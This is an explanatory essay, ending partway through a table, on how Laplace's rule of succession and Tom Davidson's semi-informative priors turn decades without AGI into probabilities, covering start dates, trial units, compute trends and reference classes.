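# Start dates, trial units and reference classes in rule-of-succession forecasts of AGI

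## How years without AGI become a probability

The rule of succession is a formula for estimating the chance that something will happen on the next occasion from how often it happened on earlier ones. It goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, and forecasters still use it when the record is short or the event has never happened. Researchers have tried for decades to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without success, and forecasters can use the rule to turn those years of failure into a probability that they will succeed by a given year.

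The fullest attempt to use the rule in this way is Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money than the human would cost. This definition is demanding enough to exclude a system that matched people at everything but cost ten times as much to run.

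Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most accounts treat as the start of AI research. Once a year this person learns how many people are working on AI, how much computation they are using, and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing about what the systems can do. Davidson then asks what this person should believe in 2021 about the chance of AGI by some later year. Davidson excludes information about the systems' abilities because estimating how far the field has come, or which steps remain, requires taking a stand on difficult questions, and he wanted a starting point that people could settle on first and adjust afterwards.

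### The sunrise problem

Someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far could estimate the chance that it will rise tomorrow by dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days. This gives 100%, whether after three days or a million. Applied to AGI, the same method gives a chance of zero for every future year, because there are no successes to count.

Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), avoids this by treating the chance itself as unknown. He begins with an urn that holds two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. Either both balls are white, in which case two white draws were certain, or only one is, in which case they had a chance of 1/4. Weighting the two possibilities by these chances gives them probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5. The chance that a third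 draw is white is then 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 9/10.

The sunrise calculation works in the same way, with a continuous range of possibilities in place of two. Let p be the chance that the sun rises on any given day, and assume that it is the same every day. Before the first morning p could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and Laplace spreads belief evenly over that range, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Each sunrise multiplies the weight on every value of p by p itself, so the low values soon lose most of their weight. A day without a sunrise would multiply the weights by 1 − p instead. After n trials with s successes, the average of p under the new weights is

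(s + 1)/(n + 2)

and this is the rule of succession. Laplace put the beginning of recorded history 5,000 years back, or 1,826,213 days, and so arrived at odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added at once that the odds are "incomparably greater" for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. The rule is for people who have the count and nothing else.

The formula is easier to remember as the ordinary fraction of successes, calculated as if one success and one failure had happened before the counting began. Davidson calls these virtual observations and credits the idea to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

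### Sixty-four failures

To carry the rule over to AGI, Davidson first treats each calendar year since 1956 as a trial that might have produced it. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 trials and no successes, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. If 2021 failed too, the chance for 2022 would be 1/67, then 1/68 for 2023, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is the product

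65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81

in which each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. What remains is 65/81, or about 80%, and the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore about 20%. The same calculation gives even odds by the end of 2085. That is the rule's general habit: whatever has gone on for some number of years has an even chance of going on for about as many again.

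Davidson chose 2036 to allow comparison with a 2016 forecast by Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring a qualitatively different future, at more than 10% within twenty years. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) had already applied Laplace's reasoning to the subject in *Predicting AGI*. They used a Pareto distribution, a continuous relative of the one Laplace's rule produces, to forecast when researchers would have a clear view of the path to AGI, a point that could come well before AGI itself.

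Davidson calculates the 20% but rejects it, because the same rule gives implausibly high odds when applied from the start of AI research in 1956. There had been no trials by then, so the chance of success in the first year was (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or 50%, and the chance of success within ten years was 10/11, or 91%. Nobody who knew anything about ambitious research projects would have accepted those odds, and the person in isolation is allowed to know that much. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of expressing ignorance, does little better, giving 82% for the ten years. If the trials are months instead of years, Laplace's rule gives 99% for the same period.

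The bad forecast for 1957 still affects the forecast for 2021, because 64 failures have only partly corrected it. Under Laplace's rule, those failures are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. Someone who also expected the task to be hard before it began has a second reason, and should end up with a lower probability. Open Philanthropy illustrates this in its shorter companion post with a building that has stood for about a month. By Laplace's rule it should stand for about another month, which is absurd, because everyone knows that buildings usually last for years.

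### Four inputs

Davidson's remedy keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster vary four assumptions that were implicit in the simple calculation. Failures count only from the start date, which Davidson calls the "regime start-time", on the grounds that earlier ones are weak evidence about the chances afterwards. Most of his calculations use 1956. A trial is a unit of effort that might have produced AGI. The calculation so far has used calendar years, but a trial could also be a percentage increase in the amount of research or computation.

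The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule fixes it at 1/2. Davidson sets it far lower by comparing AGI with other ambitious projects, and calls the resulting forecast a semi-informative prior. The last input, the number of virtual successes, controls how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate.

Write the first-trial probability as 1/N and the number of virtual successes as v. The imaginary record with which the forecaster begins then holds v successes in vN trials. After n real failures it holds v successes in vN + n trials, and dividing through by v gives the estimate for the next trial:

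E(p) = 1/(N + n/v)

Here E(p), the expected value of p, is the forecaster's best estimate of that unknown probability. Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1. While n is small, the estimate stays close to the first-trial probability. Once n/v is much larger than N, the estimate depends mostly on the number of failures, and the starting belief hardly matters.

A forecaster who is confident about how hard the problem is should use a large number of virtual successes, so that failures change the estimate little. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explainer from an AI forecasting group, gives an example with a first-trial probability of 1/100. After 100 failures, one virtual success brings the estimate down to 1/200, while ten bring it down only to 1/110. Davidson thinks the second drop is too small, since a forecaster who believed in a yearly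 chance of 1/100 would have given only about 37% to a century of failure. He also tries a tenth of a virtual success, which lowers the estimate to 1/600 after just 50 failures, even though 50 years of failure would not be very surprising at those odds. He prefers values between a half and one. This range is a judgement by eye, but the choice within it has little effect on the forecast. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, going from one virtual success to a half lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

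### From one year to many

With one virtual success there is a short formula for any stretch of future trials. After n failures the next trial fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n). If it does fail, the one after that fails with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on up to the kth, which fails with probability (N + n + k − 2)/(N + n + k − 1). Multiplying these together cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, so the chance that all k trials fail is (N + n − 1)/(N + n + k − 1). Subtracting from one gives the chance of at least one success:

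k/(N + n + k − 1)

For the years from 2021 to 2036, n is 64 and k is 16. Laplace's N = 2 gives a probability of 16/81, the same 20% as before. N = 100 gives 16/179, or 8.9%, and N = 300 gives 16/379, or 4.2%.

The formula also helps check whether a first-trial probability is sensible. With n = 0 and k = N − 1, it gives exactly one half, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 means even odds of success within the first 299 years of trying. Most people will find that easier to judge than the chance of building AGI in 1957.

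Setting n to zero while keeping k at 16 shows how much the years without AGI lower the forecast. The last column below gives the probability that a forecaster would have assigned, before research began, to AGI arriving within the first sixteen years.

| First-trial probability | Chance for 2021, after 64 failures | Chance by 2036, after 64 failures | Chance over 16 years, with no failures yet |
|---|---|---|---|
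| 1/2 | 1/66 | 20% | 94% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% | 14% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Sixty-four years of failure greatly lower the estimate of someone who began at 1/2, but barely change that of someone who began at 1/1000 and so expected those failures. Davidson concludes that the long record of failure is a good reason to distrust very confident forecasts of early AGI, but a poor reason to think it very unlikely. Within this method, a figure for 2036 well below 5% comes mainly from assuming at the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. Evidence that the method leaves out, such as a view about how far today's systems fall short, could also justify a low figure.

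All of this assumes that p is the same in every trial, which cannot be literally true. It implies that AGI was most likely to arrive in the first year of research, although it was surely more likely in 1970 than in 1957. To see how much this matters, Davidson built a version in which AGI needs several independent achievements, each with its own rule of succession. The yearly chance then starts very low, climbs for some decades and slowly declines. He kept the probability of success within the first 100 years the same as in the simple model, so that only the timing changed. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 in the simple model, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% for two achievements and to 6.9% for a hundred, because probability had moved from the early years to later ones. The comparison assumes that the forecaster has no idea how many of the achievements are still missing.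 A forecaster who knew that several were missing would have to lower the estimate.

### The published estimate

Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 is about 8%, and other inputs he finds plausible give 1% to 18%. For 2100, his central estimate is 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. His central first-trial probability is 1/300 for a trial of one calendar year, which on its own gives only the 4.2% in the table. The estimate rises to about 8% because he also counts trials by research effort and by computation, both of which he expected to grow quickly.

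To combine the versions, Davidson gives each a starting weight, including 10% for the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI, and then adjusts the weights by how well each version predicted the lack of AGI up to 2020. If that outcome had a 50% chance under one version and 25% under another, equal starting weights would become 67% and 33%. Davidson acknowledges that he chose the starting weights by intuition, and he expected other people using the same framework to arrive at different numbers.

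The estimate also depends on when it is made. For a fixed target year, n and k have a constant sum, so each further year without AGI reduces the numerator by one and leaves the denominator unchanged. With N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 16/379 at the end of 2020 to 11/379, or 2.9%, at the end of 2025. In 2021, Davidson made the same adjustment to his full estimate for readers who already felt able to rule out AGI before 2026, which lowered it from 8% to 4.6%.

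## When to start counting and what counts as a trial

Laplace's rule doesn't specify when to start counting failures to build AGI, so a forecaster has to choose a start date. The forecaster also has to choose whether to measure trials in years, research or computation. How much either choice matters depends heavily on the first-trial probability.

### Candidate start dates

The choice of start date depends on when success first became a real possibility, because failures before that date are meant to be weak evidence about the chances afterwards. Davidson usually chooses 1956, because a research field with AGI among its central aims began then. A forecaster who thinks a clever enough programmer could have succeeded on any digital computer would start in 1945, Davidson's date for the first one. The case for 1650 is that philosophers had begun trying to represent rational thought as a system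 of symbols. One could even argue for 5000 BC, because people have always tried to automate parts of their work and AGI would automate all of it.

The count could also start later, around 2000, when a billion dollars would for the first time have bought machines capable of 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) per second. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Davidson's, gives this as his median estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. If AGI needs that much hardware, the failures of the 1960s show only that researchers did not have it. Someone who thinks methods mattered more than hardware might start in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest and set off the deep learning era.

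The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 for someone counting calendar years up to the end of 2020. Most of the figures are Davidson's, and the rest come from the same formula.

| Start date | Failures by end of 2020 | Laplace's rule (1/2) | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | about 7,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1650 | 370 | 4.1% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 1800 | 220 | 7% | 4.8% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
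| 1945 | 75 | 17% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 64 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 20 | 43% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |

Under Laplace's rule, moving the start date from 1800 to 2000 raises the forecast probability of AGI from 7% to 43%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving it from 1945 to 2000 raises the forecast only from 4.1% to 4.8%. A start date affects the forecast only through the failures it includes or leaves out. If the yearly estimate starts at 1/2 in 1956, failures reduce it to 1/46 by 2000, and restarting the count then returns it to 1/2. Restarting matters much less if the estimate starts at 1/300, because the same failures reduce it only to 1/344.

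### Ancient years

The row for 5000 BC gives 0.2% whatever the first-trial probability. Davidson thinks this apparently strong argument against AGI is misleading, because it assumes that a year in the Bronze Age was no less likely to produce AGI than a year in the 1990s, although technology now advances far faster.

His remedy is to count an ancient year as a fraction of a trial. He tries three ways of setting the fraction: world population, the percentage growth of the world economy, and technological progress in leading countries, measured by the growth of French GDP per person. He scales each measure so that the years from 1956 to 2020 average one trial each. The seven millennia before 1956 then count as 168 trials by population, 220 by economic growth and 139 by technological progress. He considers the last measure the most relevant but the hardest to estimate for ancient times. With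 139 earlier trials, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 3.1% chance of AGI by 2036, and even Laplace's rule gives only 7.3%.

These 139 trials have the same effect as a lower first-trial probability. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the estimate for the next trial is 1/(N + failures), so adding 139 to N or to the number of failures gives the same result. Starting in 5000 BC at 1/100 is therefore equivalent to starting in 1956 at 1/239, however many more years pass without AGI. Both give a 5.0% probability of AGI by 2036.

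A dispute about start dates is thus partly a dispute about how hard AGI looked in 1956. One person may say that people have been trying since antiquity, and another that they began at Dartmouth but faced a harder problem than optimists supposed. Both can arrive at the same forecast, and the history of early automata would not distinguish their positions. Counting the ancient years can, however, rule out high estimates. Davidson finds that including them puts the probability of AGI by 2036 between 1% and 7%, and that the low end of that range still comes from a low first-trial probability.

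### The count at the end of 2026

Davidson forecasts from the end of 2020. If the forecast is instead made from the end of 2026, assuming nobody has built AGI by then, ten years remain until the end of 2036. There would be 70 failed years counting from 1956, or 14 counting from 2012.

| First-trial probability | Start in 1956 | Start in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule (1/2) | 10/81, or 12% | 10/25, or 40% |
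| 1/300 | 10/379, or 2.6% | 10/323, or 3.1% |

The 40% depends on having given AGI an even chance of arriving in 2013, which hardly anyone would have done, and fourteen failures are too few to correct such a poor starting estimate. Choosing 2012 as the start also requires knowing that deep learning was a turning point, which can only be known from what the systems did later. Davidson's person in isolation does not have that information. Choosing 2000 requires only the price of hardware and an estimate of the brain's computing power.

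### Months instead of years

Changing the trial unit from years to months only divides the same quantity into smaller pieces, so it should not affect the forecast. Changing it from years to researcher-years should affect the forecast, because this measures a different quantity and adds information about how fast the effort is growing.

Under Laplace's rule, the length of a trial also changes the forecast. Monthly trials gave higher odds of early success than yearly ones because the rule always assigns the first trial a probability of 1/2, however short it is.

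One defence of Laplace's rule is that the choice of trial unit makes little difference after a long run of failures. Given no AGI by the end of 2020, the rule puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 19.8% with yearly trials and 20.0% with monthly ones. But the rule also made that run of failures very unlikely. Someone applying it in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI by 2020 at 98% with yearly trials and 99.9% with monthly ones.

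Defenders can also point out that the field's founders were optimists. In the Dartmouth proposal, they asked for ten people and two months, and hoped for a significant advance on at least one of several problems. That is some reason to choose a higher first-trial probability than hindsight suggests, but it is far from even odds of complete success within a year.

The early overconfidence also distorts forecasts that allow for the possibility that AGI is impossible. If a forecaster gives this a 20% chance in 1956 and updates on the failures since, Davidson calculates that, with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance that AGI is impossible rises to 29% by 2020 and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. With Laplace's 1/2, the chance that AGI is impossible rises to 94% and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 1%. The higher first-trial probability lowers the forecast because repeated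 failure is stronger evidence of impossibility when early success was expected.

Davidson stops the forecast from depending on the trial unit by choosing the first-trial probability to match a chance of success over a fixed period. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first twenty years. The first-trial probability is then 1/181 for yearly trials and 1/2161 for monthly ones. Both give a 6.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Shorter trials are more numerous but each is less likely to succeed, and the two effects cancel.

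In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for a decade and want to know the probability that the next decade will have none either. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. The probability approaches 1/2 as the decade is divided into more trials.

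Their solution drops separate trials and supposes that events arrive at some unknown average rate. They look for a starting belief about this rate that stays the same whether time is in days or years, and only one form qualifies, a weight proportional to one divided by the rate. On its own it gives no usable answer when nothing has happened yet. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add a virtual success, which agrees with what Laplace's rule gives as the trials become infinitely short. After T years without a success, the chance of a further t years without one is

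1/(1 + t/T)

With 64 years of failure and 16 years to come, the formula gives an 80% chance (1/1.25) that AGI will not arrive by 2036, and so a 20% chance that it will. Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives the same result. The formula removes the arbitrary choice of trial unit but still gives high probabilities early on. One year into AI research, it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within the next ten years. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is still too aggressive when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is short, and they recommend semi-informative priors for such cases.

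### Counting research

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1960, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020, when tens of thousands did. Davidson instead proposes counting a trial each time the total number of researcher-years so far rises by 1%, where a researcher-year is one year of work by one AI researcher.

Davidson rejects the researcher-year, the obvious choice of trial, even with a low first-trial probability. Under Laplace's rule, this unit gives a 71% chance of AGI by 2036. When a field grows exponentially, its latest years contain most of the work ever done, so equal chances per researcher-year would concentrate most of the probability of AGI in about twenty years, and in one or two orders of magnitude of total effort. Someone who does not know whether the task needs a hundred thousand researcher-years or a hundred million should spread belief more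 widely. Defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in total researcher-years does this, since going from a thousand to ten thousand contains as many trials as going from ten thousand to a hundred thousand.

He also derives the percentage unit from a standard economic model of research, in which the level of technology A grows according to

dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes whether earlier progress makes later research easier or harder. Davidson takes φ to be less than 1, because the number of researchers grew exponentially in the twentieth century while technology advanced at a roughly steady rate. Dividing both sides by A^φ and integrating over time makes A proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total of researcher-years so far. Each 1% rise in R then raises A by a fixed percentage, which is 2.01% if φ is 0.5. If each 1% rise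 in technology is equally likely to bring AGI, then so is each 1% rise in research. The assumption about technology is a judgement, and Davidson says it is not a trivial one.

The new unit needs its own first-trial probability. Davidson sets it so that the forecast would be the same as with calendar years if AI research had grown at an ordinary pace, which he takes to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. He estimates from the increase in peer-reviewed papers that AI research actually grew by about 11% a year. At that rate, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in an ordinary field. The 64 years up to 2020 count as about 159 trials, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the formula gives 40/498, or 8%, compared with 4% using calendar years.

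This doubling therefore comes entirely from the comparison of growth rates, and both rates are uncertain. Davidson's sources put the growth of AI research at 3% to 21% a year, which gives a probability of AGI by 2036 of 3.2% to 11%. His choice of 4.3% for an ordinary field is also questionable, because individual fields can grow much faster than research as a whole. Using 8.6%, which is near the top of the range for individual fields, lowers the central estimate to 5.1%.

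### Counting computation

For computation, a trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount anyone has used to develop a single AI system. This unit suits the hypothesis that progress comes from larger training runs, the computations in which a system learns from data. Davidson would have preferred to use the total for all AI research, but that is harder to measure.

One way to set the first-trial probability is to estimate how many doublings of computation have the same effect as one doubling of research. Davidson uses an OpenAI analysis, which found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is equivalent to about five and a half doublings of computation. Research growing at 11% a year would have doubled about once in that time. He rounds to five doublings and gets a 7% or 13% probability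 of AGI by 2036, depending on how much developers spend.

He averages this with three other versions, which rely on estimates of the computation done by brains and by evolution and so overlap with the bio anchors forecast. The average is 15%. Two of these versions start very late because they count only training runs above 10²¹ FLOP, a level developers first reached in the 2010s. Running a program as demanding as the human brain for two weeks would take roughly that much computation.

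A late start matters more here than for calendar years, because fast growth means more failures in the decades before it. Starting in 2000 instead of 1956 removes 44 failures from the calendar count, but about 109 from the count of research measured in ordinary years. The central estimate for research rises from 8% to 10%, and the high estimate from 15% to 25%. In one late-starting computation version, Davidson finds that the later start alone raises the estimate from about 12% to 17%.

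He gives equal weight to the estimates based on calendar years, research and computation. He thinks the last two involve more speculation but also use more information, and judges that these considerations roughly balance. He lowers the computation estimate to 13% to allow for fewer virtual successes, then averages 4%, 8% and 13% to get about 8%. The estimates are not independent, because the research estimate starts from the calendar-year one, and one of the four versions of the computation estimate starts from the research one. Much of the difference between the three estimates comes from forecasts of growth, which later data can check.

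### Computation since 2020

The forecast for computation starts from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for around $4.6 million. In his final central estimate, Davidson assumes that computation will be a hundred times cheaper by 2036 and that the largest training run will then cost $1 billion. These assumptions imply that the run would use about 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

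Developers have moved along this path much faster than a steady pace would require. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In orders of magnitude, that is about three quarters of the way from GPT-3 to the figure for 2036. The run nearly matches the 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that follows from Davidson's conservative assumption of $100 million in spending. Training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, growing by the further factor of 13 needed to reach the 2036 figure would take about 19 months.

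Spending would still have to rise some way. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) estimates that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, with substantial uncertainty. Hardware is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) projected that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin would have the capacity for more than 225 GPT-4-size runs every month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the run that Davidson tentatively placed in 2036 would take about six weeks of the whole site's capacity.

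Faster growth in training compute lowers the forecast because more trials have already failed, but raises it because more may take place by 2036. One of the late-starting versions gives even odds of AGI by the time a training run uses 10⁴¹ FLOP, an estimate of the compute used by evolution. That is 20 orders of magnitude above the version's starting point. By 2020 developers had covered 2.5 of these, and the central path added another 4.3 by 2036, for a probability of 4.3/(20 + 2.5 + 4.3), or 16%. Grok 4 brings the total covered to 5.7. If the largest run in 2036 were still only 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the remaining chance would be about 4%. Ten more years of fivefold annual growth would instead add seven orders of magnitude and give 21%.

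Growth at that rate for another decade is doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that longer training times account for about a third of the increase in computation since 2018, and that growth could slow after 2027 if training times stop increasing and developers don't make up for it with more chips. If computation grows by half as many orders of magnitude over the decade, the same version gives 12%.

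## Whether AGI belongs with the cases it is compared to

The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than any other input. Davidson estimates it from several groups of projects, then weighs the estimates by how relevant each group seems. He spent most of his effort on the framework rather than on this data. He considers all the arguments from it fairly weak, and thinks others could reasonably choose numbers three or more times higher or lower than his.

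### Four reference classes

The table shows the probability of AGI by 2036 that each class implies, counting calendar years from 1956. The percentages for 1/130 and 1/170 come from the formula for one virtual success, and the others are Davidson's.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible goals of a serious scientific field | Above 1/3000; 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Above 0.5%; 4.2% or 12% | Most |
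| High-impact technologies that scientists are now trying to build | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter version | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least |

The goals of scientific fields get the most weight because AGI has been such a goal since 1956. In a supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, Davidson lists eleven successes. Physicists went from not knowing about electrons in 1895 to having the standard model of particle physics by 1970. The atomic bomb came only 15 years after a time when nobody knew of the strong nuclear force. Steam engines took 148 years from the first commercial model to supply 80% of American power. The median time for the eleven is 75 years, which taken at face value suggests a first-trial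 probability between 1/100 and 1/50.

Davidson's conservative estimate is lower, at 1/300, which gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within the first century of research. AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list, and it may consist of thousands of specialised systems that take a very long time to complete. The list also contains only successes, so he divides the probability by three to allow for the missing failures.

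The estimated success rate depends on how many comparable projects failed. Nine of the eleven successes took less than a century. If 25 comparable projects had failed, nine of 36 attempts would have succeeded within a century, which is the 25% that Davidson uses. With 100 failures, the rate would be about 8%, the first-trial probability about 1/1100, and the chance of AGI by 2036 about 1.3%. Davidson didn't count the failures, but he suggests collecting technological predictions from 1850 to 1920 that seemed crazy at the time and checking how many came true.

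Several of the successes were also not goals that a field had set in advance. No physicist in 1895 was aiming at the standard model. The entry for the computer covers the 70 years from the first general-purpose digital machine to three billion internet users, which was not the goal in 1945. Davidson accepts that explicit goals may succeed less often than open-ended exploration, and gives this as another reason for his lower estimate.

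The class of technologies now under development provides a check on high estimates. If applying the same method to every ambitious project implied that several world-changing inventions would arrive each decade, the method would be flawed. Davidson supposes that scientists are working on ten such technologies and expects fewer than half of one to arrive within ten years. From this he gets an upper bound of 1/100, though he puts very little weight on the exact numbers. His formula gives this bound if the projects have already failed for about 90 years. For ten new projects, it gives a stricter bound of about 1/190.

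Another upper bound comes from the common objection that AGI would change the world too much to be realistic. Davidson assumes that history contains two developments this transformative and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This chance must be higher than the chance of AGI alone, so AGI's first-trial probability should be below 1/130. Two cases is a very small sample, and he allows that the true number of developments comparable to AGI may be zero.

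The reference class with the best data is notable mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found that an unsolved one had about a 1/170 chance of being settled in the next year of research. Davidson still considers this class the least informative, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. The rate at which human mathematicians settled conjectures is also now a poor guide to the future rate, because AI systems settled several famous conjectures in 2026, including the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991.

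Davidson combines the four classes by judgement, without a formula. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300 or perhaps a little higher.

### Alchemy, flight and the computer

Davidson's reviewers suggested comparing AGI with hard business problems or with ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. They also suggested measuring the time from the first idea of a technology to its realisation, as from Babbage to Turing for the computer, or from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers for flight. A forecaster could also treat AGI as the automation of 90% of today's jobs, or as a milestone in the size of the world economy. Davidson doesn't know what first-trial probabilities these reference classes would give.

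Comparing AGI to the computer and to flight gives very different rough forecasts. About a century passed between Charles Babbage's designs for a programmable machine and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Treating that century as a typical waiting time suggests a first-trial probability of about 1/100 and an 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. Flight took more than two thousand years, which suggests a first-trial probability of at most 1/2000 and a chance of AGI by 2036 below 0.8%.

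Both technologies are also on Davidson's list of successes, but with different dates. He counts flight as taking 69 years, from about 1900, when people were about to manage it, to the moon landing, whereas the reviewers start from when people first dreamed of flying. So the waiting time in a reference class also depends on a choice of start date. That choice matters far more here than it did for AGI, because a waiting time of 69 years leads to a very different first-trial probability than one of two thousand years.

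The ancient ambitions would give the lowest estimates, since flying to the moon is the only one of the reviewers' examples achieved so far. Davidson considers a similar worry, that his framework would assign too much probability to finding the philosopher's stone or to the coming of the Messiah. He answers that a forecaster should use different inputs for such events, because no serious scientific field is working towards them, people have hoped for them since antiquity, and they may well be impossible. He thinks AGI is different because the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist and because most experts think AGI is feasible.

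The brain is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that AGI is possible but not how long people will take to build it. Birds showed the ancient Greeks that flight was possible, but people took another two thousand years to achieve it. The appeal to experts relies on a kind of evidence that Davidson says he excludes. He counts a technology as feasible only if many experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable share think it may be possible within decades. *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* cites recent surveys of AI researchers to show that AGI qualifies. But his list of evidence to exclude includes researchers' beliefs about when AGI will arrive, and a person isolated since 1956 would not have seen the surveys.

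A forecaster can make part of the choice of reference class without a view on how hard AGI is. It was clear in 1956 that a research field was forming around the goal, which separates AGI from teleportation. But anyone who then groups AGI with nuclear power rather than immortality is already assuming that it will take decades rather than millennia. Davidson makes this kind of judgement when he lowers his estimate because AGI may be harder than the successes on his list. The descriptions of the classes do not settle the matter either, because "ambitious" and "serious" could apply to many projects. Davidson acknowledges that his choice of inputs might not change if the definition of AGI were slightly easier or harder to meet.

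The reference classes are more useful for ruling out extreme first-trial probabilities. A value of 1/10,000 would mean a 1% chance of success in the first century of research, which is hard to defend given how much other fields have achieved in that time. Choosing a value between 1/1000 and 1/100 is mostly a judgement about how difficult AGI is.

### The same chance every year

Even a well-chosen reference class would be little help if the rule of succession could not forecast events like AGI. Critics of the model object that research is not a series of independent trials with the same chance of success. The first attempts at an invention usually have no chance because prerequisites are missing, and once those are in place, success may be almost inevitable.

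A constant chance of success is a fair description of Thomas Edison's search for a light bulb filament, but not of the whole history of electric lighting. No amount of effort in ancient Greece would have produced an electric light. By the early nineteenth century Humphry Davy could make electric lights, but they were too expensive and short-lived for ordinary use. Edison later tested thousands of plant materials as filaments. His tests were somewhat like draws from Laplace's urn, since any of the untried materials might have worked.

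Davidson suggests a later start date as one remedy. Someone who thinks success was impossible in the first ten years could start from 1966, for example, though the chance would really have risen gradually rather than jumped in a single year. His main reply is that the version of his model in which AGI needs several achievements gives a similar forecast for 2036.

Suppose AGI needs two achievements, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100. The chance of completing any given one within 100 years is 100/199, so the chance of completing both is (100/199)², or about 25%. A single achievement with a first-trial probability of 1/300 has about the same chance of being completed in that time. But the chance of completing both achievements in the first year is 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 300 for the single achievement.

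The chance of both achievements is (64/163)², or 15.4%, by the end of 2020, and (80/179)², or 20.0%, by the end of 2036. The difference is the probability that AGI arrives between those dates. Dividing it by the 84.6% chance that AGI had not arrived by 2020 gives a conditional probability of 5.4%, compared with 4.2% in the simple model.

Davidson also simulated a version in which researchers must complete the steps in order, with at most one step per trial. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI stays below the simple model's for about 50 years and then rises above it. From then on, the two differ by less than a factor of two. He expects the same of other reasonable models, though he says his argument for this is not conclusive.

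Davidson keeps the chance of AGI within the first 100 years fixed, so each achievement has to be easier when more are required. The first-trial probability for each one is 1/100 if there are two, 1/30 if there are five and 1/17 if there are ten. Someone who thinks that more requirements make AGI harder would let the 100-year chance fall instead. If the first-trial probability for each achievement stays at 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 3.1% when three are required and to about 0.02% when ten are.

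Davidson argues for fixing the 100-year chance on the grounds that his historical examples probably needed several breakthroughs too, so an estimate based on them already allows for this. He thinks AGI may need unusually many, which is part of why he chose a figure as low as 1/300. This defence is reasonable, but it makes his reply depend on the reference classes. The models with several steps show that the timing of success within the first century matters little for 2036, but not that 25% is the right chance for that century.

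The forecast also falls sharply for someone who knows that several achievements needed for AGI are still missing. Davidson shows this by applying Laplace's rule to each one, counting from 1956.

| Achievements known to be missing in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
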